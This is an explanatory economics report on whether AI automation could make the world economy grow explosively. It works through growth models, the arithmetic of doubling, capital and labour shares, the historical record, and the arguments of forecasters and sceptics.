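# Explosive Economic Growth from AI: What an Economy That Doubles Every Year Would Mean for Wealth, Savings and Returns to Capital

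## What it means for an economy to double every year

Explosive economic growth is growth of world output above 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the recent rate of about 3 percent. Output is the value of the goods and services an economy produces in a year, at market prices and corrected for inflation. The usual measure for a single country is gross domestic product (GDP). The richest countries have lately grown by about 2 percent a year, and no large economy has ever sustained growth of 30 percent.

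Artificial intelligence could speed up growth by removing a limit on the supply of workers. A country can build more factories but not more workers, and extra factories are worth less and less without people to run them. The economist Herbert Simon predicted in 1960 that machines would soon be able to replace all human labour. If machines could do every task in production, including building more machines (known as full automation), the workforce could grow as fast as factories could build it. Some AI researchers and executives now think something close to this is years rather than generations away, and a few of them talk of an economy that doubles in a few years, or even in one. Many economists doubt it. Who is right affects ordinary decisions such as how much to save, because a year's income put aside now might become a fortune or hardly matter.

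### Who has predicted what

The latest round of argument began with a 2026 post on X by Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. He advised "pricing in economic doublings into your mental models of the 2030s", and Elon Musk endorsed the post. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, took it to mean growth of 100 percent a year and compared that with two lower figures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of 10 to 15 percent a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the essay *Situational Awareness* that the coming decade could bring 30 percent a year or more.

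Douglas's sentence doesn't specify how long each doubling would take. It refers to doublings in the plural within one decade, so at least two, which would need growth of about 15 percent a year. Ten doublings would need 100 percent. Douglas's other remarks are closer to the lower rate. In a podcast interview recorded in August 2026, which appears in Chinese translation in 虎嗅网's *Anthropic核心技术负责人称蒸馏会毁掉前沿研发，中美AI竞赛不会单边暂停* (2026), Douglas and an Anthropic colleague, Nicholas Marwell, expected models to match or surpass people at everything done on a computer within a few years, with physical work to follow once robots are good enough. One of the two (the edited text doesn't make clear which) added that humanity's intellectual and physical capacity to produce might double, on the way to a world where almost everything costs no more than the energy that goes into it, but gave no period for the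 doubling. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic研究员：2030年代，普通人或比今天的富豪过得更好*, a Chinese financial news item, Douglas also held that by the early 2030s AI might add capacity equal to a second world GDP, provided that investment in computing power keeps growing fast. If all that capacity became output by 2032, growth would average about 12 percent a year. Annual doubling is therefore Moll and Imas's own reading, and Douglas probably meant something slower or had no interval in mind.

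Musk's own forecasts also fall well short of an annual doubling. On 2 September 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *AI + Robots Equals To Over 100% Growth In Global Economy* (2026), Musk told a G20 meeting that AI might raise world output by 20 to 30 percent, or $20 trillion to $30 trillion a year. A week later Musk wrote that AI and robots together would more than double the world economy in less than ten years, which requires growth of a little over 7 percent a year. This forecast rests on a guess that there may be a billion humanoid robots within a decade, each producing perhaps five times as much as a person. That would be like adding 5 billion workers to the roughly 3.5 billion people now at work, and if output rose in proportion, it would reach about 2.4 times its present level. In a post of 18 September, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to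 4%* (2026), Musk guessed that American growth would rise from about 2 percent to about 4 percent in 2027, or perhaps higher.

e15's *Umělá inteligence nastupuje, ale k 15procentnímu růstu má daleko*, a Czech article on AI and ageing economies, reports that Amodei mentioned growth rates of 5, 10 and 15 percent but warned that there is no scientific way to work out such numbers, because the situation has no precedent. These forecasts are hunches from people who are close to the technology and have an interest in its success. The highest yearly rate any of them has stated as a number is Aschenbrenner's 30 percent. Annual doubling is still useful as an extreme case, because it shows most clearly what very fast growth would require.

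### The arithmetic of doubling

Growth compounds because each year's increase applies to a total that includes earlier increases. If g is the yearly growth rate, output doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years. A common shortcut, 70 divided by the percentage rate, works for rates of a few percent but is inaccurate at high ones. For 100 percent growth, it gives 0.7 years instead of one.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Output after 5 years (today = 1) | After 10 years | After 15 years |
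|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 23.4 | 1.16 | 1.34 | 1.56 |
| 15 percent | 5.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.1 |
| 30 percent | 2.6 | 3.7 | 13.8 | 51 |
| 100 percent | 1 | 32 | 1,024 | 32,768 |

After 15 years, an economy that doubles annually is 640 times the size of one that started at the same size and grew at 30 percent a year. With annual doubling, each year's output also exceeds the combined output of all earlier years of the boom (32 is more than 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16), so at any moment most of what people had produced in the boom would be less than a year old.

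Moll and Imas recommend that forecasters first ask how much richer the economy will be in 15 years, then work out the growth rate this implies, rather than start by picking a rate. Doubling in 15 years takes only 4.7 percent growth a year. Growing tenfold takes 16.6 percent, and another 15 years at that pace would make the economy a hundred times as rich as today's. Growth will not jump overnight, and a slow start would require faster growth later. If the economy grew only 2 percent a year for the first five years, it would have to grow nearly 25 percent a year for the next ten to be ten times as rich by year 15.

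Musk puts world output at around $100 trillion a year, or about $12,000 per person. Ten annual doublings would raise that to about $12 million per person, and fifteen to nearly $400 million.

Moll and Imas bet that most people, asked in this way, would settle on lower growth rates than if they had been asked for a rate directly. They may be right, but people judge what growth is plausible by the growth they have lived through, and that has changed before. In *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0, using estimates compiled by the economic historian Brad DeLong. The first doubling took about 1,000 years and the next about 600, followed by doublings of 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. Anyone in 1570 who judged by experience would have dismissed a 15-year doubling as absurd, yet world output doubled in 15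 years between 1960 and 1975. The acceleration stopped there, as the next doubling, which ended in 1995, took 20 years and the one after it took more than 20. So growth can speed up many times over, but the last half-century is evidence that the acceleration need not continue. The fastest doubling corresponds to growth of 4.7 percent a year, the rate that Moll and Imas call massive, and even that owed a good deal to a population growing by about 2 percent a year.

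Statisticians calculate real GDP growth by averaging the growth of each good, weighted by how much people spend on it, because haircuts and computer chips can't be added together. This is why the Stanford economist Phil Trammell said in an interview with the research group Epoch AI that "real GDP is not a quantity". If computing makes up 10 percent of spending and its volume doubles while all else stays the same, output rises by about 10 percent. If computing then becomes so cheap that it makes up only 1 percent of spending, the next doubling adds about 1 percent. An economy could therefore produce a thousand times as much computing while its total output grew far less. For measured output to double, the goods on which people spend most of their money have to double too, or new goods have to draw spending away from them.

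### Why more machines have not been enough

Capital is everything productive other than human labour, such as machines, buildings, software and computer chips. It wears out or goes out of date, and this yearly loss is called depreciation. To replace and add to its capital, an economy must invest part of its income instead of consuming it. The fraction it invests is the saving rate. Each year, capital grows by investment minus depreciation.

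Extra saving cannot make an economy double every year unless capital also becomes far more productive. In round numbers meant to resemble present conditions, an economy has capital worth three years of output, invests 24 percent of its income and loses 5 percent of its capital each year. Investment adds 8 percent to capital, so capital grows by 3 percent after depreciation. If people consumed nothing and invested everything, investment would add 33 percent and capital would grow by 28 percent. For capital to double in a year, even with everything invested, each dollar's worth would have to yield more than a dollar of output a year, about three times as much as in the example. If people consumed half their income, it would have to yield about six times as much.

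So far the opposite has tended to happen when capital has grown faster than the workforce. In a haulage firm with ten drivers, the first ten lorries each put a driver on the road. An eleventh helps only when another is in the workshop, and a twentieth mostly takes up space. Economists call this diminishing returns. With a fixed workforce, each further unit of capital adds less output than the one before.

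Economists usually write this as the Cobb-Douglas production function, Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α). Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and A is technology, meaning how much the economy can make from given inputs. The exponent α is the percentage by which output rises when capital alone rises by 1 percent. With α at 0.4, a typical value, doubling the capital while the workforce stays the same raises output by only 32 percent. A thousand times as much capital gives about 16 times the output. To reach 1,024 times today's output by adding capital alone, the economy would need more than 33 million times today's capital. This is why lasting growth in output per person has depended on better technology and not just on more equipment.

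Growth models that do yield explosive rates change this exponent. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* explains that prominent projections of explosive growth draw on the AK model, in which α equals 1. Labour then drops out of the equation, output rises in proportion to capital, and returns stop diminishing. That assumption is at least coherent if machines can replace the drivers as well as the lorries. Moll and Imas are sceptical of explosive growth, but they agree that nothing in standard growth theory rules out an economy that doubles every year in the 2030s. They doubt five practical assumptions that such an outcome requires.

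### Who gets the income

All income from production goes either to workers, as wages, or to owners of capital, as profit, rent and interest. These fractions are called the labour share and the capital share. In rich countries the labour share has been around 60 percent for decades. How the labour share changes as capital accumulates depends on how easily machines can replace people.

Capital and labour are gross substitutes if more capital raises the capital share. Suppose a packer and a packing robot in a warehouse each handle 100 parcels a day, and packers and robot owners are paid the value of what each packer or robot adds. With ten packers and ten robots, half the income goes to the robots' owners. With thirty more robots, the warehouse handles 5,000 parcels a day instead of 2,000, and the owners' share rises to 80 percent. The packers' share falls from 50 to 20 percent, though each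 packer still earns the value of 100 parcels a day.

Capital and labour are gross complements if more capital lowers the capital share. The haulage firm's trade is an extreme case, because a lorry without a driver earns nothing. With ten drivers and nine lorries, drivers compete for lorries, and the lorries' owners can keep most of the takings. If the owners add two lorries, one stands idle. Owners then compete for drivers, and most of the takings go to the drivers, even though the amount of capital has risen. The Cobb-Douglas function lies on the border between gross complements and gross substitutes, so the capital share stays at α however much capital accumulates.

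The same property of the economy therefore affects two questions that are easily confused: whether growth can be this fast, and who would gain if it were. If people remain necessary for something that others keep wanting to buy, a shortage of workers limits growth and new machines sit unused, like the spare lorries. The capital share only partly determines who gains, because that also depends on who owns the capital and what governments tax and hand out. Even if workers received only 5 percent of income in an economy 1,024 times the size of today's, total wages would be about 85 times what they are now. Conversely, automation could move most income from workers to owners even if the economy never grew faster than 5 percent a year.

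## The case that full automation could produce explosive growth

The argument for explosive growth starts from economists' standard theory of growth and drops one assumption, that machines can't replace workers. The simplest version assumes only that machines can build and run more machines. A fuller version adds research that improves the machines. Output funds this research, so growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. The argument also draws on history, because world growth sped up over the thousands of years when more output meant more people.

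### Capital without a fixed workforce

The AK model describes an economy in which a haulage firm can double its business by buying twice as many lorries and machine drivers. Setting α to 1 in the Cobb-Douglas function gives Y = A × K, where A is the value of output that one dollar of capital yields in a year. If an economy's capital is worth three years of output, A is one third.

Let s be the saving rate and δ the fraction of capital lost to depreciation each year. The economy adds s × A × K to its capital and loses δ × K, so capital grows at the rate s × A − δ. Output is proportional to capital, so it grows at the same rate. This rate doesn't depend on how much capital the economy has, so growth can continue at that rate until the economy runs out of something machines can't make. The table gives the A an economy needs if 5 percent of its capital wears out each year.

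| Growth per year | A needed if 24 percent of output is invested | If 50 percent | If everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 30 percent | 1.46 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 100 percent | 4.38 | 2.10 | 1.05 |

With today's A and today's saving rate, a fully automated economy would grow by 3 percent a year, no faster than the world economy does now. Automation removes the limit on growth through capital accumulation, but explosive growth also requires each dollar of capital to yield more. It would have to yield over four times as much as it does today for 30 percent growth, and 13 times as much for annual doubling. Capital that goes out of date quickly, as computer chips do, would have to yield even more. If the economy lost 30 percent of its capital each year, 30 percent growth would need an A of 2.5.

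A would rise if machine workers were cheap. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) put the cost of the computing needed for one machine worker at about $15,000, based on an estimate that a computer needs about 10^15 operations a second to match a human brain. They then took a model of the American economy in which technology stands still and investment pays for both equipment and machine workers. Growth in this model exceeds 30 percent a year if a machine worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output invested. If that share is a fifth, the limit is about $15,000, the same as their estimate. At the same investment share, annual doubling would require machine workers to cost less than about $2,700 each.

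Estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely. At 10^16 operations a second, a machine worker would cost $150,000, and the economy would have to invest its entire output to grow by 30 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu note that the price of computing was halving about every two and a half years, which would make up this tenfold difference in a little over eight years. Their calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies, and they cite about $100,000 for an industrial welding robot.

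The amount of equipment each machine worker needs affects growth even more than the worker's price. Labour's exponent in the model is 0.7, so growth is fastest when 70 percent of investment goes to machine workers and 30 percent to everything else. That leaves each machine worker with about $6,000 of equipment and buildings. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, the United States has $70 trillion of capital and 165 million workers, or more than $400,000 per worker. If a machine worker needed as much capital as a person does, its own $15,000 price would add little to the total, A would stay near one third, and growth would stay near 3 percent.

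So explosive growth depends on machine workers needing much less capital, or on better technology. Some of that reduction is easy to imagine, since a plant that runs one shift could run three. If the whole economy used its capital three times as intensively, A would be about 1 and growth would be about 19 percent at today's saving rate.

People might save less once they expected to be rich. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), a review of the theory, Trammell and Korinek find that, on the usual assumptions about how people trade present against future consumption, saving can't fall fast enough to prevent growth from accelerating if machines also keep improving. Saving could even rise, because automation would shift income towards owners of capital, who tend to save more of their income.

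Trammell and Korinek also show that machines needn't do every job. The capital stock can grow explosively as long as machines can make more machines. If capital doubles every year this way, and consumer goods are still made with both capital and labor in a Cobb-Douglas production function with a capital share (α) of 0.4, consumption rises by 32 percent a year, which counts as explosive. If labor and capital were gross complements in making consumer goods, though, consumption would grow only as fast as technology made each worker more productive.

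If machines that can do all work are possible at any fixed cost, rising wages will eventually make them worth building even if they never get cheaper, though this could take a very long time. A machine worker that cost twenty times as much as a person would become worth building after about 150 years of 2 percent wage growth. The argument is a reason to expect fast growth at some point, but almost no reason to expect it in the 2030s.

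### Output that pays for research

Many factories can use the same design at once. Doubling the number of factories takes twice as many machines and workers but no new designs, and if the designs also improve, output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns. The researcher David Roodman gives an example in an essay for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it doubles all four. Twice the labour, capital and skills would double output, and twice the technology doubles it again, so output reaches 4. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so it adds four units to each input instead of one. Each input triples from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. In the next generation, output would rise 49-fold.

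In Roodman's example, a new idea is as easy to find in the third generation as in the first. Real research gets harder, since the number of researchers has grown exponentially for about 80 years while income per person in the leading economies has grown only at a constant rate. Erdil and Besiroglu give a condition for acceleration that allows for this. Suppose output is Y = A × K^β, where A is technology, K is capital, including machine workers, and β is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1 percent. Let r be the percentage by which technology eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 percent. If the economy puts constant shares of its output into capital and research, a 1 percent rise in both raises output by r + β percent. Growth accelerates when r + β is greater than 1, because output rises by more than the inputs did and the next round of investment is proportionally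 larger. When r + β is less than 1, each round is smaller than the last and the loop dies out.

Erdil and Besiroglu set r at 0.32, an estimate for the American economy from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Growth then accelerates only if β is above 0.68. If machines took over research while production still needed people, β would be about 0.4 and the sum 0.72, so the loop would die out. If machines took over production too, β would be close to 1 and the sum about 1.32. This fits what Trammell and Korinek find across a wider range of models. Automating production alone raises growth dramatically, because machines can then make more machines, whereas automating research alone may not. They find that the effect of automating research depends on how well many machines can work on it at the same time.

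Even with a sum of 1.32, an economy already growing 30 percent a year would take about seven years to reach annual doubling. Each doubling of output would raise A by about 25 percent, if technology kept up with research spending and research kept its share of output. The economy would therefore need about five more doublings, which would make it some thirty times larger. Annual doubling in the 2030s would require explosive growth to begin within the next few years, or research to be much more productive than it has been in the past.

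Diminishing returns to ideas would have to be far worse than Bloom and colleagues found to break the argument. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources in income at below 5 percent. If that share held after full automation, β, the exponent on capital, would be 0.95, and r would only have to exceed 0.05, less than a sixth of the estimate. Even with no research loop, steady technical progress would raise growth by much more than it does now. When technology improves by 1 percent a year, long-run output grows by 1 ÷ (1 − β) percent a year, which is 1.5 percent if β is one third and 20 percent if it is 0.95. These figures depend on natural resources keeping a small share of income while machines multiply, which would not happen if energy or materials became a bottleneck.

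Erdil and Besiroglu think it very unlikely that unexpectedly hard research would prevent explosive growth, partly because cheap machine workers could produce such growth without any research. But that would work only if machine workers need little capital, so the equipment question from the simpler model applies here too.

### Ten thousand years of acceleration

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson notes that the growth rate of world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. He attributes this to a feedback loop in which more people had more ideas, the ideas raised output, and the extra output fed more people. Because all the important inputs grew with output, there were increasing returns. The loop broke in the richest countries around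 1880, when families began to have fewer children as they got richer. Since about 1900, income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady 2 percent or so a year. If AI systems could do the work of people, extra output would again buy extra workers and researchers.

David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, modelled world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 to see how well such an account fits. Output rises from $1.6 billion to about $74 trillion over that period. Roodman's equation lets growth rise with the size of the economy and adds random shocks to represent plagues and wars. When the equation is run forward from 2019, output becomes infinite in 2047, give or take 16 years. That is impossible, so Roodman takes the date as a sign that the equation must stop working before then. Davidson reports that the same model gives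 a median of 2043 for the first year of growth above 30 percent, with an 80 percent range of 2034 to 2065.

A similar forecast has already failed. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population figures and extended it until it reached infinity, on 13 November 2026. The curve fitted the past well, but population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

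Roodman's model has also made important errors. When he fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95 percent of the simulated histories. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also well above what earlier data implied, and since 1990 it has been below. So the industrial revolution looks like more than random variation around a smooth trend, and the recent slowdown looks real. Davidson calculates that models of this type would put current growth at about 7 percent. Correcting for that delays their date for explosive growth by about 40 years.

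The oldest figures are close to guesses. The value for 10,000 BCE is an estimated 4 million people times $400 each, roughly bare subsistence, and the next one comes 5,000 years later. Scholars widely use the population estimates of Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Davidson accepts that growth may not have accelerated between 5000 BCE and 1500. He found that it did when he checked the data, but the researcher Ben Garfinkel studied the question at greater length and reached a different conclusion. Most papers on very long-run growth describe a single jump around the industrial revolution.

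Some evidence for the loop doesn't depend on output data. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that were cut off from one another after the last ice age: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. The probability of such a match by chance is 1 in 120. But five regions is a small sample, and the regions with more people were also larger and differed in many other ways. Davidson lists other possible explanations as a question for further research.

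The argument from machine workers uses only the ordinary theory of modern growth, so people who distrust the ancient data can still accept it. Steady growth is hard to explain. Davidson found that most models produce a constant growth rate only if some parameter has exactly the right value. The most convincing exception, in Davidson's view, is the theory that a steadily growing number of researchers has offset the rising difficulty of research. This theory implies that economic growth will slow as population growth slows, unless machines become researchers.

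Erdil and Besiroglu are more cautious. Since farming began, growth has sped up about thirtyfold, and one new limit, the birth rate, has stopped the acceleration. Using that as a base rate, they estimate a 40 percent chance that another limit would appear before growth rose a further tenfold. They then lower the estimate because they think the combined returns to capital and labour are well above the 0.68 needed for growth to accelerate.

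### How likely the argument's holders think it is

In a 2021 report, Davidson thought there was more than a 30 percent chance that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time for explosive growth this century, and more than a one in three chance that it would then cause such growth. Together these imply a chance of more than 10 percent. Elsewhere in the report, Davidson put the overall chance by 2100 at about 30 percent. Davidson made these estimates before ChatGPT was released, and doubted that explosive growth would come within 20 years because no large sector was then growing nearly fast enough.

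Erdil and Besiroglu ask the narrower question of whether, if AI can do nearly all tasks, world output will at some point this century exceed its previous record by 30 percent within a year. They think this is about as likely as not and consider any probability below 20 percent unreasonably low. They find increasing returns the strongest argument for it, followed by the rapid multiplication of machine workers. They have less confidence in a third argument, that even a one-off jump in output could be large enough. If 10 percent of tasks still needed people and tasks were moderately hard to substitute for one another, output could rise a hundredfold. That would mean growth of 58 percent a year if the rise took ten years, but less than 10 percent a year if it took fifty.

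They also rate nine objections. They call it very unlikely that the difficulty of research, a preference for services provided by people, physical limits or the modest record of earlier technologies would prevent explosive growth. They call the other five unlikely to prevent it: regulation, scarce inputs such as land and energy, slow automation, unreliable AI and faulty statistics.

Erdil and Besiroglu compare regulating AI to Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s it banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers took out machines, blueprints and people anyway. The comparison is imperfect, because Britain was trying to stop the technology from spreading, not to restrain its use at home. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that training runs need so much computing that governments could find and restrict them,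 at least for a time. But they expect the controls to fail over decades, as better software makes training cheaper and governments want the military and economic gains.

One of the objections they take most seriously is that automation could be slow. If output rose 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth would average only 12 percent a year. They doubt that automation would take so long, and think the slowest plausible transition is 30 to 40 years. The same rise over 35 years would average 30 percent a year. Growth would probably be uneven. The last tasks to need people would be holding everything else back, so automating them would bring the largest gains.

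If AI couldn't be trusted to work alone, the effect would be much the same as slow automation, because people would still have to supervise it or make decisions, however capable it was. Erdil and Besiroglu say that leaving 25 percent of tasks to humans could be enough to prevent explosive growth if other tasks were very poor substitutes for them. They consider both assumptions pessimistic.

If nine objections to explosive growth each had an independent one-in-ten chance of being right, there would be a 61 percent chance that at least one was right. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that the objections are linked. If machine intelligence turns out to be very good at solving problems, it will get around many obstacles at once, and if it doesn't, many will limit growth together. That makes the combined chance smaller than 61 percent, but it also means that most of their answers could fail if they are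 wrong about how much extra intelligence is worth.

### Automating AI research first

Research into AI could be automated before most other work. This takes little speculation, since AI systems already write most of the code at the companies that build them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) predicts that they will do most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. Davidson's work since 2021 has turned to the consequences of this automation.

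If only research improves, r has to be greater than 1 for progress to speed up, because the stock of capital isn't growing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies this test separately to progress that makes AI systems more capable and progress that lets the same chips run more of them. Efficiency gains increase the number of AI researchers, much as population growth increases the number of human researchers. Without efficiency gains, the number of AI researchers would be fixed, and a fixed number can't keep progress growing exponentially when ideas get harder to find. Capability has to keep rising too, or tasks that only people can do will limit how fast research can go.

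The r of 0.32 is for the whole economy, and r for AI software could be different. In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, Forethought, a research group that Davidson joined after the 2021 report, estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain acceleration on its own. The chance is about 50 percent for better software, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips. This order fits the AK model, since a second chip factory makes as many chips as the first, while a second round of ideas is harder to find. These estimates are judgments about AI progress, and total output would rise much less if people spent a shrinking share of their income on software.

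In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy with several research sectors, where progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Better software, for example, can help design better chips, which can run more software. They call this the technological feedback loop. There is also an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. No single sector has to overcome them by itself, so a field whose own r is below 1 can still take part in an acceleration.

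Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and only 5 percent of the work automated in other sectors, output in the model went to infinity within six years. That requires much less automation than the near-total automation Davidson had in mind in 2021. Output can't actually become infinite, so the result, like Roodman's date, means that growth has left the range in which the equations hold. They also find that bottlenecks don't change the result if automation spreads through the remaining tasks fast enough. That is a demanding condition, and much of the disagreement with sceptics is about whether automation will spread at anything like that speed.

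Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines these pieces in a simulation. Spending on computing power makes AI more capable, more capable AI automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing and research. The bare AK formula assumes that people invest a constant fraction of income and that the money turns into working machines at once, whereas in GATE investment depends on what it will earn, and expanding quickly costs more. Users can change the assumptions and see how growth changes, but the model doesn't assign probabilities to the resulting scenarios. Delays needn't rule out explosive growth. When Erdil and Besiroglu spread the effect of investment over several years in their own model, growth fell only slightly.

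All these calculations assume far more research than has ever been done. Standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion whether there are a thousand of them or a trillion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful pieces, do them at the same time and combine the results. If a trillion machine researchers all had to wait for the same experiment, they would get little done. The article still concludes that automated research would probably bring a technological explosion, but the number of researchers has only risen gradually in the past, so history can't show how much these limits would delay it.

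## The case that growth would stay far below that

Sceptics of explosive growth mostly accept that AI will become very capable, but they argue that even a few tasks machines still can't do could keep growth far below 30 percent a year, because output depends on those tasks too. A home inspector might spend one hour in each house and nine hours writing the report. If software wrote the report instantly, the inspector could visit ten houses in the time one takes now, but better software couldn't raise that number any further.

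### How a few slow tasks limit output

A whole economy can behave like the inspector. Suppose machines do the tasks that account for 90 percent of spending, people do the other 10 percent, and output is Y = 1 ÷ (0.9/M + 0.1/H), where M is the amount of work machines do and H is the amount people do, both set to 1 today. If M and H both double, output doubles. If only M grows, 0.9/M shrinks towards zero and output approaches 10 × H. With the same people working at the same speed, the economy can never grow to more than ten times its current size.

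The table gives output if machine work doubles every year and human work stays the same.

| Year | Machine work (M) | Output (Y) | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 82 percent |
| 3 | 8 | 4.7 | 53 percent |
| 5 | 32 | 7.8 | 22 percent |
| 8 | 256 | 9.7 | 3 percent |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9.9 | 1 percent |

Growth is explosive for four years and has almost stopped by the tenth. The price of machine work falls faster than people's use of it grows, so its share of spending drops from 90 percent to 22 percent after five years and to less than 1 percent after ten. By then another doubling of machine work adds almost nothing. The ceiling therefore allows a short boom but not lasting fast growth.

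The height of the ceiling depends on how well one task can stand in for another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, people use σ percent more of it relative to the other. In the equation above, σ is 0.5. If σ is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of any one task would make output unlimited. If σ is below 1, tasks are complements and every one is essential. In that case, if machines can do an unlimited amount of the tasks that account for a share s of spending, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)).

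| Tasks that machines do without limit | Output if σ = 0.3 (today = 1) | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2 percent of spending | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work, one third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 90 percent of spending | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

The software and cognitive-work cases come from *Past Automation and Future A.I.* by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), who think 0.3 is the most realistic value of σ. At that value, unlimited machine output in 90 percent of the economy would make the whole economy only 2.7 times as large. If that took 15 years, growth would average less than 7 percent a year.

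Their evidence for a low σ is indirect. Most studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour find values below 1. One review puts the average at 0.3, and more recent papers put it between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits for σ because they include the gains from moving whole tasks from people to machines. They also point to computers. A chip holds 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computing equipment fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to about 3 percent. If computing were a good substitute for other things, its share should have risen.

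The table probably understates the ceiling, because it keeps every worker in the same kind of task. If machines took over all cognitive work, office workers would look for other jobs. Suppose office workers made up half the workforce, all moved to the tasks that still needed people, and did those tasks as well as the people already there. With σ at 0.3, output would then rise by about 48 percent instead of 19 percent. Spread over ten years, that would still add only about 4 percentage points a year to growth.

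### What past automation suggests

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those whose productivity rises slowly, including many services, tend to grow. Economists call this the cost disease. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, combines it with automation. In the paper's model, automating more tasks raises capital's share of income, but the falling price of what machines make lowers it. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, the two effects can balance. The economy then grows at a steady rate, and workers still receive about two thirds of income when machines do almost all tasks.

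Their model fits the puzzling record of the twentieth century, when automation advanced steadily but neither growth nor the capital share rose much. It also suggests that more automation does not necessarily speed up growth. But they warn that the result depends on how quickly automation proceeds, which economists don't know enough to predict.

Erdil and Besiroglu complained in 2023 that many objections to explosive growth came without numbers, and Jones and Tonetti have since supplied some. To measure how far automation had gone, they had an AI research tool from OpenAI list the tasks that each industry has needed for decades, then estimate how much of each task machines did at different dates. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. On average, machines took on 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

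Jones and Tonetti then worked out how much faster machines had improved at their tasks than people had. Productivity, meaning output beyond what extra capital and labour explain, grew by 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023. Machines and other capital received 35 percent of income on average, so each point by which machines improve faster than people adds 0.35 points to productivity growth. The automation estimates imply that people's improvement at given tasks and all other sources of progress together contributed roughly nothing. Machines must therefore have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people. Across the sectors they studied, the lead ranged from 3.2 points in farming to 9.5 in computers and electronics.

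People have barely improved at doing the same tasks without machines. Jones and Tonetti doubt, for example, that a graduate today can invert a matrix by hand much better than a graduate in 1950 could. In their account, most of the benefit of automation comes from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. If machines had improved just as fast since 1950 but had taken over no more tasks, American business would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth.

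These figures depend heavily on the AI tool's answers. When Jones and Tonetti halve the rate of automation, the lead in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and in software it turns negative. The abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), put the lead at 5 points or more on a slightly different definition. The general pattern is more credible than any of the numbers.

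Their forecast comes from a model in which machines also take over research, so that automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. In one of their two scenarios, machines everywhere keep improving at their past rate in private business as a whole. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13 percent richer than they would have been without the acceleration. For about 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether machines can eventually do every task or 3 percent of tasks need people forever.

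In the other scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent a year, twice the rate in the slow scenario, then passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people, which again means only that growth has become too fast for the equations to describe. Jones and Tonetti regard the two scenarios as extremes and expect something in between. Neither produces annual doubling in the 2030s, but their model doesn't exclude explosive growth within the lifetimes of today's workers.

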